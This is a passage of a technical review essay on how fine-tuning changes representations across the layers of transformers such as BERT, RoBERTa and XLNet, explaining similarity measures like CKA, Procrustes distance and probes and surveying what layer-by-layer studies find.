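# Domain-specific signal across the layers of fine-tuned transformers, and whether late layers override earlier task knowledge

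## Layers, domains and how representations are compared

A transformer is a neural network that takes in text, or some other input, as a sequence of small pieces called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. Almost all current language models are transformers. Developers usually train them in stages. During pretraining, a model learns general patterns from a very large body of text, typically by predicting words. During fine-tuning, developers train it further on a smaller dataset chosen for a particular purpose, such as answering questions or classifying reviews as positive or negative. The *base model* for a round of fine-tuning is the model as it was just before that round.

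Researchers who compare a fine-tuned model with its base model usually find that the two differ most in the *late layers*, roughly the last third of the stack, nearest the output. Fine-tuned models also tend to do worse on kinds of text that the fine-tuning data did not include. One possible explanation is that fine-tuning changes the late layers so that they override something useful the model had already learned, but other explanations fit the same observations. Much of the disagreement is about what a similarity score between two layers can establish, which depends on what a layer does.

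### What a layer adds and what the output head reads

The model first replaces each token with a vector, its embedding. In BERT-base, a 12-layer model from Google that much of this research uses, the vector has 768 numbers. Each layer then computes something from the current vectors and adds the result to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the *residual stream*. For a single token, layer $\ell$ does this:

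$$x^{(\ell)} = x^{(\ell-1)} + a^{(\ell)} + m^{(\ell)}$$

The term $a^{(\ell)}$ comes from attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and $m^{(\ell)}$ comes from a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) describes the common arrangement, in which attention comes first and each part takes as input a normalised copy of the stream, rescaled to a standard size. The vector $x^{(\ell)}$ is the token's *representation* at layer $\ell$.

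After the last layer, the stream holds the embedding plus everything that any layer has added. Elhage and colleagues point out that information stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it. They also found components whose weights suggest that they do this, by reading a piece of information and writing back its negative. So a late layer cannot change what an early layer wrote, but it can cancel that contribution or add something larger to the stream.

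The *output head* turns the final vector into an answer. In a language model it is a matrix with one column for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the final vector by a column gives that token's score, or logit, and a further step converts the scores into probabilities. Because the final vector is a sum, the score is a sum too. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) writes the logit of a word $w$ as

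$$\text{logit}_w = x^{(0)}U_w + \sum_{\ell} a^{(\ell)}U_w + \sum_{\ell} m^{(\ell)}U_w$$

where $U_w$ is the column for $w$. Each layer casts a kind of direct vote. An early layer also acts indirectly, through the later layers that use its output, so a small direct vote does not make a layer unimportant.

The formula leaves out the normalisation that most models apply to the final vector before it reaches the output head, as shown in the output equation in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Normalising divides the whole sum by a measure of its size, so a very large late contribution shrinks the share of all the other terms even if it cancels none of them. BERT normalises after every addition, which rescales the older terms repeatedly, so the plain sum is only a useful approximation for BERT.

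A classifier built on BERT has a much smaller head. *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues, 2020) describes two versions. The first uses only the last-layer vector of a special classifier token at the front of the input to predict whether one sentence follows from another. The second finds the answer to a question in a passage by using each token's vector to score that token as a possible start or end of the answer.

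Fine-tuning keeps this architecture, apart from a new head if the task needs one, and adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce errors on the new data. Any layer's contribution may change, and the changes accumulate because each layer works on the output of the layers below. A large difference from the base model at layer 12 can therefore come from changed weights in any of layers 1 to 12. But if developers freeze the first four layers, the representations there match the base model's exactly, and all the change comes from later layers.

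### Task, domain and two meanings of "earlier"

A model's *task* is what it must do with an input, and its *domain* is the kind of input it receives. If a team fine-tunes a model to judge sentiment in film reviews and a hospital then uses it on patients' feedback, the task stays the same but the domain changes. The word "unpredictable", for example, is praise for a thriller but a complaint about a drug's side effects. Asking the model to name the lead actor in the same film reviews would instead change the task and keep the domain.

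Film reviews are *in-domain* for this model and patients' comments are *out-of-domain*. Both labels are relative to the fine-tuning set, and they say nothing about what the base model has seen. Merchant and colleagues, for instance, used held-out examples from the fine-tuning dataset as in-domain inputs and random Wikipedia sentences as out-of-domain ones. BERT's pretraining text included Wikipedia, so the out-of-domain inputs were thoroughly familiar to the base model. For their question-answering model the line is blurrier still, because the passages in that dataset also come from Wikipedia. Part of the contrast there is one of format: a question with a passage against a lone sentence. (They repeated the comparison with the questions alone.)

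A second, more serious ambiguity is that "what the model learned earlier" can mean either what its lower layers compute, which comes earlier in the processing of an input, or what it learned in previous training, which comes earlier in time. The *source task* is whatever the model had learned to do before the latest round of training, whether in pretraining or in previous fine-tuning, so it is earlier in the second sense. Knowledge of the source task may be in any layer. For example, BERT's top layers help predict missing words before fine-tuning, so they already hold source-task knowledge.

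The claim that late layers override earlier knowledge covers at least two different events. Fine-tuning could rewrite the late layers and destroy source-task knowledge stored there. Or the lower layers could still supply what the source task needs, while the new late layers outweigh its effect on the output. Knowledge is lost only in the first case, and a measurement that shows only that the late layers have changed can't distinguish between the two.

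### Four ways to compare

In all the comparisons, researchers feed one fixed set of inputs to both models, record the representations at a chosen layer, and stack them into two matrices, $X$ for the base model and $Y$ for the fine-tuned one, with one row per input. Studies differ in which vectors they record. Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021), in *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, kept only the classifier token. Merchant and colleagues drew 5,000 tokens at random. Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, averaged over all the tokens in each of 290 inputs, at seven depths. A classifier token could well change more than an ordinary word does, because the head reads its last vector directly.

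Subtracting one matrix from the other can mislead because individual coordinates carry no fixed meaning. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the residual stream, and every matrix that interacts with it, without changing the model's behaviour. The standard scores therefore compare how the inputs are arranged relative to one another, which rotation does not change.

**Linear CKA**, short for centred kernel alignment, is the most common. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for comparing networks. First centre both matrices by subtracting each column's mean. Then

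$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X \rVert_F \,\lVert Y^{\top}Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator looks like a comparison of coordinates but equals a comparison of inputs. Take the dot product of every pair of inputs in the base model, do the same in the fine-tuned model, multiply the matching entries of the two tables and add them up. The denominator rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1. A score of 1 means that the two tables are the same up to a constant factor.

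Four inputs are enough to see it work. In the base model they sit at (1,0), (−1,0), (0,1) and (0,−1), which are already centred. Rotating all four by any angle leaves every dot product as it was, so CKA stays at 1. Now stretch the first axis threefold, which gives (3,0), (−3,0), (0,1) and (0,−1). Then

$$X^{\top}X = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\quad Y^{\top}Y = \begin{pmatrix}18&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\quad Y^{\top}X = \begin{pmatrix}6&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

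and CKA is $40/(\sqrt{8}\times\sqrt{328})$, about 0.78. No two inputs have merged. Any division of the four points that a straight line could make before, a straight line can still make. One direction has grown strong, and that alone has cost the score more than a fifth of its range.

In two dimensions, CKA never falls below $1/\sqrt{2}$, about 0.71, however far one stretches the axis. With inputs spread evenly along $p$ axes, the lower bound is $1/\sqrt{p}$, which is about 0.04 at BERT-base's width of 768.

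The opposite error is just as easy to produce. Erasing the second axis of the stretched version puts the last two inputs both at (0,0), so nothing can tell them apart. Yet CKA between the stretched and flattened versions is 0.99, because the score hardly responds to other directions once a single one dominates.

Kornblith and colleagues deliberately chose a score that is sensitive to stretching. Older scores based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which looks for the best-correlated combinations of coordinates in two representations, ignore any reversible linear change and would give the stretched example a perfect 1. Kornblith and colleagues proved that any score with that property gives the same result for all full-rank representations with at least as many dimensions as there are inputs, so it cannot distinguish between them. They also argued that the size of each direction is meaningful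 in a trained network, because gradient descent learns along the strong directions first and networks trained from different random starts develop similar strong directions.

**Procrustes distance** asks how closely one arrangement can be laid over the other. In Billa's version one centres both matrices, scales each to unit size, and finds the rotation (reflections allowed) that minimises the remaining gap:

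$$d(X,Y) = \min_{R^{\top}R=I} \lVert X - YR \rVert_F$$

A distance of zero means the two representations are identical except for any differences in overall position, size and orientation, which the measure ignores. The maximum is $\sqrt{2}$. Both representations must have the same width, which a fine-tuned model and its base model normally do. The threefold stretch gives a distance of 0.46. Erasing the weak axis gives 0.32, although the CKA score for that change was less than 0.01.

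**RSA**, representational similarity analysis, came to machine learning from neuroscience. It builds a table of similarities between all pairs of inputs for each model, then correlates the two tables. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) stress in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that RSA is a family of measures, because what it ignores depends on the similarity function used. Merchant and colleagues used the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which for 5,000 tokens gives about 12.5 million pairs per table. Cosines ignore the length of each vector. On the stretched example, RSA with cosines returns exactly 1 because all four points lie on the axes and stretching leaves the angles between them unchanged, though it would have changed the direction of any point off the axes.

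**Linear probes**, by contrast, need labels. Researchers freeze the model and train a linear classifier on one layer's representations to predict a property, such as a review's sentiment or whether a text is medical. Accuracy on new inputs shows how well a linear classifier can extract that property. It reflects only information that helps predict the label, and it depends little on how strong that information is in the representations, because the classifier can put a large weight on a weak signal.

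| Change to the four inputs | Linear CKA | Procrustes distance | RSA with cosines | Can a probe separate the last two inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate all of them | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Stretch the first axis threefold | 0.78 | 0.46 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Then erase the second axis | 0.99 | 0.32 | Undefined | No |

(The last row compares the arrangement before and after the erasure. RSA has no value there because a vector of length zero has no angle.)

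### What a probe leaves open

The informative measure of a probe is how far it scores above a baseline. Merchant and colleagues probed for eight linguistic properties, using a shallow network as the classifier. The part-of-speech probe scored 97.5 on BERT-base, but it still scored about 84 on a BERT with random weights, which had learned nothing. The gap was much wider for relations between entities, at 79.5 against 39.

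A low score has its own ambiguity, because the information may be present in a form that a linear classifier cannot use. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, make this precise with a quantity called usable information. Fix a family $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted readers, for instance all linear classifiers. The usable information in a representation $Z$ about a label $Y$ is the drop in the best achievable prediction loss when a reader from that family gets to see $Z$:

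$$\text{usable information} = L_{\text{blind}} - L_{Z}$$

Here $L_{\text{blind}}$ is the lowest average loss any reader in $\mathcal{V}$ can reach without the representation, and $L_{Z}$ is the lowest any reader can reach with it.

When a model encodes a label nonlinearly, its representation can contain plenty of information about that label in the ordinary sense but almost none that a linear probe can recover. Two layers that look different to a restricted probe may look the same to a more flexible one. This matters for fine-tuned models because their output head is also fixed and usually linear.

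Probes show what information is available in a model's representations, but not whether the model uses it. Merchant and colleagues could still read syntax from BERT with probes after fine-tuning, although earlier error analyses had shown that fine-tuned models relied on shortcuts such as word overlap between two sentences. They interpret this to mean that the linguistic information remains in the representations but may never reach the prediction. To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to intervene by removing or altering it inside the network, running the remaining layers, and checking whether the answer changes.

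### How far to trust a similarity score

CKA can fall to nearly 0 while the network still works. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) proved that moving the representations of one group of inputs far away in a single direction drives CKA towards a limit proportional to $\rho/(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the share of inputs in the smaller group. If the smaller group is one outlier among 10,000 inputs, that factor is about 0.0001. They then shifted a whole class in an image classifier's representations, in a direction that crossed no boundary between classes. CKA fell to nearly 0, but the same linear classifier still sorted both the original and shifted versions with over 90% accuracy. Moving a single image's representation a long way had a similar effect.

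Davari and colleagues also trained the network to produce CKA scores of their choosing while keeping its outputs. The original classified 85.9% of test images correctly. Versions whose layers all looked alike under linear CKA, or all looked different, classified between 85.4% and 85.5% correctly. They also made the grid of layer-by-layer scores form a picture of a Christmas tree. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't optimize for such patterns, and they say that some of the transformations they studied may not arise in many applications. But some do, and they cite work showing that a few dominant inputs account for large blocks of high similarity in normally trained networks. According to a derivation in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025), adding enough irrelevant random noise to a copy of a representation also lowers its CKA with the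 original, although the signal is still there.

Fine-tuning studies often report that the middle layers have hardly changed, so the more worrying failure for them is a similarity score that stays high after a layer has lost information. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested for this by deleting the principal components of a BERT layer (its independent directions of variation), starting with the weakest. They recorded when each score showed a larger difference than it did between two BERTs trained from different random seeds. On the last layer, CKA did so only after they had deleted 97% of the components, by which point the accuracy of a sentiment probe had fallen from 80% to 63% (chance is 50%). Procrustes distance detected the loss at about 85% of components, with the probe at 70%. A weighted form of CCA detected it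 at about 55%, but failed a different test because it measured a larger distance between the seventh layers of two differently seeded models than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model.

That yardstick is lenient for fine-tuning. A fine-tuned model starts from its base model's weights, so the natural comparison is with a second fine-tuning run, and much smaller differences may count as real. CKA is least responsive to small differences. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) derives that the drop in CKA grows with the square of a small disturbance. In the four-point example, a 10% stretch lowers CKA by 0.004 and a 20% stretch lowers it by 0.016, so a score of 0.99 does not mean that 1% of the representation has changed.

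Having too few inputs can also inflate CKA scores. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains that standard CKA drifts towards 1, even for unrelated random matrices, as the number of dimensions outgrows the number of inputs. A corrected version removes this drift and can be negative. With 290 inputs and at least 768 dimensions, Billa's scores are at risk of this inflation. It should affect the shape of the curve across layers less than the absolute values, because every layer in a given model has the same inputs and the same width.

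Two representations can have a perfect similarity score and still lead to different outputs. In the four-point example, suppose the head calls an input positive when its first coordinate is above zero. If the points are rotated by 180 degrees and the head stays the same, CKA is 1 and Procrustes distance is 0, but the head gives the opposite answer for the first two inputs. Almudévar and Ortega prove that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity, meaning that both representations support the same predictions. But their theorem assumes that the representations contain exactly the same information about the input and that each gets the best possible head. A CKA of 0.95 and a head fixed during fine-tuning meet neither condition. Functional similarity does not guarantee representational similarity either, because two models can solve a task equally well while discarding different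 irrelevant details.

Klabunde and colleagues reach a similar position from a practical angle. If two models give different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the last classification step accounts for the whole difference. But different representations can still produce the same outputs. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) resets individual layers, either to their starting weights or to new random ones, and measures how closely different scores track the resulting test accuracy. Linear CKA tracked it less closely than two alternatives, one based on disagreement between activations and one on JS-divergence, a measure of the gap between two probability distributions. Within a single model, *No Free Efficiency* (2026) notes that high CKA between consecutive layers shows that their geometry is similar, not that the second layer does nothing.

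Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures and asking what kind of similarity each one captures. Billa uses two, Procrustes distance and 1 − CKA. If they agree, a trend across layers is less likely to be an artifact of one formula, but their agreement doesn't show that the trend is related to failure in a new domain. Ding and colleagues tested whether distances between models, computed only from in-domain inputs, predicted how differently the models performed out of domain. Sometimes they did, but on one set of models none of the measures did better than chance.

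## What layer-by-layer comparisons find

A fine-tuned transformer usually diverges from its base model in the layers nearer the output, but the layer where this begins varies considerably with the fine-tuning task and how the base model was pretrained. How much a layer changes is also a poor guide to how much the model's answers depend on that layer.

### BERT on three tasks

Most of the later studies cite a comparison by Merchant and colleagues, who fine-tuned BERT-base separately on three tasks. In MNLI, a set of about 433,000 sentence pairs, the model judges whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In SQuAD, the model marks the part of a Wikipedia passage that answers a question. In dependency parsing, the model works out the grammar of a sentence by deciding which word each word depends on, and how.

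They then fed Wikipedia sentences to each fine-tuned model and its base model and compared the two at every layer, using RSA on 5,000 tokens. Because results can vary between training runs, they pretrained BERT from scratch three times, fine-tuned each copy on all three tasks and averaged the results.

All three tuned models barely differed from the base model in the layers nearest the input. Further up they separated. The MNLI model changed least, and still scored 0.84 at the second-to-last layer. The SQuAD model behaved like the base model through layer 7 and then dropped steeply. The parsing model began to depart at layers 4 and 5. (Merchant and colleagues treat the very last layer as a special case because it depends heavily on what the output head reads.)

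The common summary that fine-tuning changes the late layers fits MNLI well, SQuAD roughly, and parsing hardly at all, since more than half of the parsing model's layers changed. The 0.84 figure comes from Wikipedia sentences, which are out-of-domain for MNLI. On MNLI's own sentence pairs, the fine-tuned model differed more from its base.

RSA shows which layers changed, but those layers may not have needed to change. Merchant and colleagues tested this by freezing the embeddings and the bottom $k$ layers at their base values and training only the rest. MNLI accuracy did not fall much until the freeze reached the last two layers. SQuAD performance fell markedly once three or fewer layers were free to change, and parsing performance fell with even fewer layers frozen.

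Freezing doesn't account for useful features that the upper layers of the base model may already hold. In a second test, the researchers therefore removed the upper layers and fine-tuned the rest. Three layers were enough to come close to full performance on MNLI, and five on SQuAD. Parsing again needed more.

BERT can learn MNLI by changing only its last few layers, and it can also learn it when it has only its first three. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore happens to put the change in the late layers, although a good solution was also available in the earlier ones. Merchant and colleagues suggest that optimization may partly explain this, because the training signal is strongest near the output and weakens in earlier layers. Billa later examined that possibility over 240 fine-tuning runs.

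The parsing result is surprising because earlier probing work had found a lot of grammatical information in BERT before any fine-tuning, so parsing should have needed the least change. But BERT still had plenty of room to improve. A probe that reconstructs the grammatical tree from the representations did better on the parsing model from layer 5 onwards, about where RSA shows the departure. Merchant and colleagues guess that building a tree takes several layers because trees are hierarchical, but they leave the question open. The result suggests, at least, that a base model that already holds the relevant information may still change deeply when developers fine-tune it to use that information.

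### Late layers that the model can do without

Phang and colleagues compared the layers of a tuned model with one another and with the base model. They used three variants of BERT. RoBERTa has 12 layers and an improved pretraining recipe. ALBERT has 24 layers that share one set of weights. ELECTRA has 12 layers and learns to detect words that another network has swapped into a sentence. They tuned each model on twelve tasks, for up to 10,000 steps per task, and computed CKA on the classifier token.

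In the untuned ALBERT, neighbouring layers were similar, and the similarity faded gradually with distance. After tuning on RTE, a small dataset of the same type as MNLI, the layers fell into two blocks, roughly the first 10 and the last 14. Layers closely resembled only the others in their own block. The early block resembled the base model. The late block resembled no layer of the base model, but it did resemble the late block from a second fine-tuning run with a different random start. The same two blocks appeared in almost every tuned RoBERTa and ALBERT model, and the boundary was often sharper in RoBERTa.

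Similar representations in late layers suggest that those layers are redundant, because each layer only adds to the residual stream. If the stream looks much the same after layer 12 as after layer 8, layers 9 to 12 have added little or more of what was already there. In that case, the output head should work nearly as well on the layer-8 representation.

Phang and colleagues passed representations from intermediate layers straight to the existing head without any retraining. A RoBERTa model fine-tuned to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative scored 96.1 with all its layers and 95.5 without the top four. On many tasks, ALBERT could lose an even larger share of its layers with little loss in performance.

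Removing the top four layers of RoBERTa, the last third of the model, lowered its score on Yelp reviews by only 0.6 points, even though those layers had been tuned on that data. This fits poorly with the idea that late layers override earlier knowledge, since they would have to contribute enough to change the answer.

The hypothesis can survive this result, but only in a modified form. One option is that the decisive change happens at the boundary between the two blocks, which in ALBERT lies before the middle of the stack, and that the later layers only carry it forward. Another of Phang and colleagues' experiments fits that picture. They trained a fresh head on the intermediate layers of the base model and another on the same layers of the tuned model, and the base model's version did far worse. Fine-tuning had thus made the classifier token useful for the task well below the top. (Part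 of this gap is to be expected in RoBERTa, whose pretraining has no objective that uses the classifier token.)

A second possibility is that the late layers do little on in-domain inputs and more on out-of-domain ones. Phang and colleagues tested their shortened models on validation data for the tasks they had tuned them on, where the early and late layers are likely to agree. A more informative test would be to run a Yelp-tuned model on patients' feedback with and without its top four layers. If those layers override useful source-task knowledge, removing them should raise accuracy, but if accuracy stays the same or falls, they are not the problem.

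The CKA result alone would be weaker evidence. In a two-class task, the classifier tokens may vary mainly along one direction, from clearly positive to clearly negative, and CKA reflects little else when one direction dominates. Layers could then score as nearly identical while differing in ways that matter for unusual inputs. However, the removal experiment doesn't depend on CKA, and it supports the same conclusion.

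In a third experiment, Phang and colleagues skipped runs of layers inside tuned RoBERTa models. Skipping any single layer often made almost no difference, except for the first, which badly hurt performance on several tasks, including judging whether sentences are grammatical. Skipping more than two consecutive middle layers seriously hurt performance on MNLI and RTE, while a model tuned on film-review sentiment still performed well until three or four were skipped. Several of the later layers could be skipped with little effect.

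Unlike RoBERTa and ALBERT, ELECTRA had late layers that were mostly dissimilar to one another, in many tasks right up to the second-to-last layer. Its accuracy collapsed when the top layers were removed. Even with a retrained head, accuracy fell quickly after the loss of one or two layers. Phang and colleagues suspect that the pretraining objective is the cause. ELECTRA is trained to make a yes-or-no prediction about each word, whereas RoBERTa and ALBERT are trained to predict missing words from a large vocabulary.

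### How far the late layers move

Two other studies of BERT-type models give nearly opposite impressions of how much fine-tuning changes them. In *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) grouped the word representations at each layer into 600 clusters. Many clusters have a recognisable theme, such as names connected with television. They then measured how many concepts the tuned and base models shared, treating two clusters as the same concept if at least 95% of the words in one also appeared in the other.

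After tuning on film-review sentiment, BERT and the multilingual model XLM-RoBERTa shared many concepts with their base models in the lower layers and almost none near the output. ALBERT shared them only in the first two or three layers. Durrani and colleagues attribute this to its shared weights, which make it harder to keep old knowledge in some layers while learning something new in others. What the late layers lose depends on whether it is useful for the new task. In the last layers of the sentiment-tuned BERT, fewer than 5% of clusters still matched a part of speech, and new clusters had formed of words found only in positive reviews or only in negative ones. When they tuned BERT to label parts of speech instead, over 80% of the clusters in the final layers matched one, compared with at most 23% in the base model.

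Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, reached a much milder conclusion. They tuned BERT-base on part-of-speech tagging, on labelling grammatical relations and on two tasks about the meanings of prepositions. For each layer, they measured the distance between every pair of label clusters (nouns and verbs, for example) and correlated these distances with those in the base model. The correlation stayed above 0.5 even in the higher layers, although the clusters moved much further in those layers. In a two-dimensional projection, the shifts of their centres spanned about 25 units along the first axis at layer 12, against 4 at layer 2. The clusters largely kept their relative positions, and Zhou and Srikumar informally describe the change in the higher layers as slight.

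Differences in method explain much of the disagreement. A 95% threshold can make a gradual shift look like a complete loss, because a cluster stops counting once a few of its words leave it. Even at the embedding layer, before the first transformer layer, Durrani and colleagues found an overlap of only 52% for BERT, 46% for XLM-RoBERTa and 38% for ALBERT. RSA shows very little change in BERT there. Some of the missing overlap probably comes from the clustering itself, so Durrani and colleagues' conclusion that every layer changes substantially needs some caution.

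Zhou and Srikumar's measure errs in the other direction. It uses only the labels of the fine-tuning task and ignores everything inside a cluster, so a layer could lose much unrelated information without affecting the score. Their tasks are also close to what BERT learned in pretraining, since its representations separated the labels before fine-tuning. A correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the distances.

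Both studies find that deeper layers change more during fine-tuning. Whether the late layers seem to change slightly or extensively depends on which properties of the representation are measured, and neither study's measure was designed to capture the properties that matter in a new domain.

### Larger models and other kinds of data

The same slope appears in Llama-2-7B-chat, a 7-billion-parameter large language model from Meta. In *RECALL*, Wang, Wan and colleagues (2025) tuned separate copies of the model on five datasets: film-review sentiment, questions on Wikipedia passages, Indian medical entrance exams, reading tests from Chinese schools, and English-to-French translation of TED talks. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. They gave different copies the same inputs and compared the copies layer by layer.

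The copies stayed similar in the lower layers and diverged in the deeper ones. The film-review and school-reading models remained fairly close in the middle and upper layers, while the medical and translation models drifted far apart. Wang and colleagues describe the second pair as coming from different domains, but the two models also perform different tasks. One picks a letter from A to D and the other writes French, so the comparison can't show how much of the divergence is due to the medical subject matter.

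The choice of measure also affects how to read the slope. Wang and colleagues describe these curves as RBF similarity in the main text and as cosine similarity in the appendix. For two vectors $r$ and $r'$, the RBF version is

$$S = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert r - r' \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is a scale that they set to 1 in their main experiments. This score depends on absolute distance. Two vectors that lie 0.1 apart score 0.995. If both grow tenfold they lie 1 apart and score 0.61, although the angle between them is unchanged and their cosine similarity is exactly what it was. Vectors in the residual stream tend to grow with depth as each layer adds to them, so an RBF curve could slope downwards even if every layer had changed by the same proportion. A cosine curve would not have this problem.

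These curves compare tuned models with each other, not with their common base, so two models that had moved far from the base in the same direction would still look alike.

*Layer-Wise Evolution of Representations in Fine-Tuned Transformers* (Nadipalli, 2025) compared tuned models with their base in a small study of BERT on film reviews, Spotify app reviews and news headlines. Cosine similarity began near 1.0, declined gradually and dropped notably after layer 10, most steeply for the news model, which classified headlines by topic. In versions of BERT with eight, four and two layers, similarity was higher overall the fewer layers the model had. Nadipalli averaged all the activations for a dataset into a single vector per layer before comparing. CKA subtracts this mean, so the study adds a finding that CKA studies leave out, which is that the mean also moves most in the late layers. But the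 arrangement of individual inputs can change completely while their mean stays the same, so a score near 1.0 in the early layers is weak evidence that nothing has changed there.

The same pattern appears in protein language models, which are transformers trained on sequences of amino acids. In *Analysis of Quantized and Efficiently Adapted Protein Language Models*, Zeisler, Clancy and colleagues (2026) tuned models from seven families, ranging from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on six tasks, such as predicting how brightly a fluorescent protein glows. On held-out proteins, nearly all the tuned models had very high CKA with their pretrained versions in the first layers, and the larger differences came in the middle and late layers. This held for both full fine-tuning and QLoRA, a variant of LoRA that also compresses the frozen weights to 4 bits, though QLoRA changed the representations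 less.

Zeisler and colleagues also tested how useful each layer was for the task by predicting a protein's measured value from its ten nearest neighbours in that layer's representation. The predictions generally improved with depth in the tuned models, and broadly did so in the pretrained models too. Fine-tuning strengthened this existing pattern, which makes it less surprising that most of the change occurs in the late layers.

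### Models that had already learned a task

Nearly all of these comparisons start from a pretrained model, which was trained to predict hidden or upcoming tokens. The claim about earlier *task* knowledge is easier to examine in a model that learns one specific task and then trains on another. In *SliceFine*, Kowsher, Polat and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison while studying a method that trains only narrow slices of each weight matrix, a few rows or columns wide. They first tuned a model on MRPC, where it decides whether two sentences from news stories mean the same thing, then trained that model on each of six tasks and measured CKA, layer by layer, against the MRPC version.

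The representations stayed close to those of the earlier model, even in the final layer, after further training on MRPC itself or on QQP, the task of judging whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates. After further training on film-review sentiment or grammaticality judgements, the upper layers drifted, and they drifted further as Kowsher and colleagues widened the slices from one row or column towards seven. The models' output probabilities also changed little for MRPC and QQP and more for the other two tasks.

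Moving from news sentences to Quora questions in QQP changes the domain but leaves the task almost the same, and the late layers hardly changed. They did change when the task changed. If that held generally, a large late-layer change would mostly be a sign of a new task, and a model could enter a new domain without one. But this is a single pair of datasets, and the method restricts how much the model can change. Drift grew with the width of the slices, so full fine-tuning might well have produced more. The scores also don't show whether the later models could still recognise paraphrases in news text.

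Even a clear measurement of drift would not settle whether the drift does harm. Zhou and Srikumar took BERT-base models fine-tuned on different tasks and trained a small classifier on the last layer to identify the function of a preposition. The classifier scored 87.8% on the untuned model. On a model tuned for the closely related task of identifying the semantic role of prepositions, it scored 88.5%, and 27 of the 40 label clusters had moved further from their nearest neighbour. On a model tuned for part-of-speech tagging, it scored 83.2%, and all 40 clusters had moved closer. Part-of-speech tagging gives every preposition the same label, so tuning for it favours representations that leave out the differences needed to identify function. Both models had changed in their late layers, but the effect on the preposition-function task depended on the direction of the change.

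### Exceptions

Ankh Base appears to be an exception among the protein models, because its CKA is low in the early and middle layers and rises again towards the end. These scores compare a version tuned with QLoRA to one tuned with full fine-tuning. They suggest that the two methods reached similar final representations through different intermediate ones, but they don't show that Ankh's representations moved away from the pretrained model's in the early layers and returned to them in the later ones. Zeisler and colleagues also found Ankh and its relative ProtT5 hard to train, with results that varied widely. ProtT5 and the newer Ankh3 Large both followed a more usual pattern, with the two versions diverging in the later layers.

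XLNet is a better-founded exception. It has 12 layers like BERT-base, but it learned to predict words in shuffled order. In *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021) tuned BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA on MNLI with identical settings. They then used RSA to compare each tuned model with its base model on 5,000 sentences, averaging over the tokens in each sentence. BERT and ELECTRA changed mainly in their top layers, while XLNet changed drastically. The pattern across the three models was similar when they were tuned on grammaticality and on film-review sentiment.

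Fayyaz and colleagues report that XLNet changes most in its higher layers. In their probing experiments, they measured how much each layer's representations help compress the labels of grammatical relations between words. A score of 1 means that the representations don't help, and a score of 10 means that the labels take up a tenth of the space they otherwise would.

| Layer | BERT, before and after tuning | XLNet, before and after tuning | ELECTRA, before and after tuning |
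|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4 → 7.9 | 9.4 → 8.4 | 9.3 → 9.3 |
| 6 | 14.5 → 13.5 | 14.1 → 13.5 | 14.4 → 14.4 |
| 12 | 11.1 → 9.8 | 7.3 → 3.1 | 13.6 → 12.0 |

XLNet and BERT both lose some grammatical information at every depth in the table, and BERT loses slightly more in the middle layer. At the top, XLNet's score falls by more than half, while the other two fall by about an eighth. On this measure, XLNet is an extreme case of the usual pattern. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that its upper layers change more easily because they hold less linguistic information to begin with. XLNet stores most of that information in its early layers, whereas ELECTRA stores it in its late ones. The large change also helped XLNet on the task itself. Before tuning, its last layers were no better for MNLI than BERT's, and sometimes worse, but after tuning XLNet outperformed BERT.

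Fayyaz and colleagues found that ELECTRA's representations changed relatively little during fine-tuning, but Phang and colleagues found that the model needed its top layers. RoBERTa's late layers came to resemble nothing in its base model, yet the top few were dispensable on many tasks. Late layers can therefore diverge sharply from the base model while barely affecting the answer, or diverge less and still decide it.

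## Where domain information sits, as distinct from task information

When a fine-tuned model's late layers diverge from those of its base model, the cause may be a new task, a new domain or only a new output format. Ordinary fine-tuning tends to change all three together. For example, fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions from medical exams exposes the model to medical vocabulary and trains it to answer questions and to reply with a single letter. A similarity curve against the base model doesn't separate the effects of these changes.

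Researchers have tried to separate domain information from task information in three ways. They have trained models for the same task on different domains, varied task and domain independently so that every combination occurs, and fed one fine-tuned model different kinds of text. The results don't fully agree, partly because the studies use "domain" in different senses and measure different things.

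### Many domains against one

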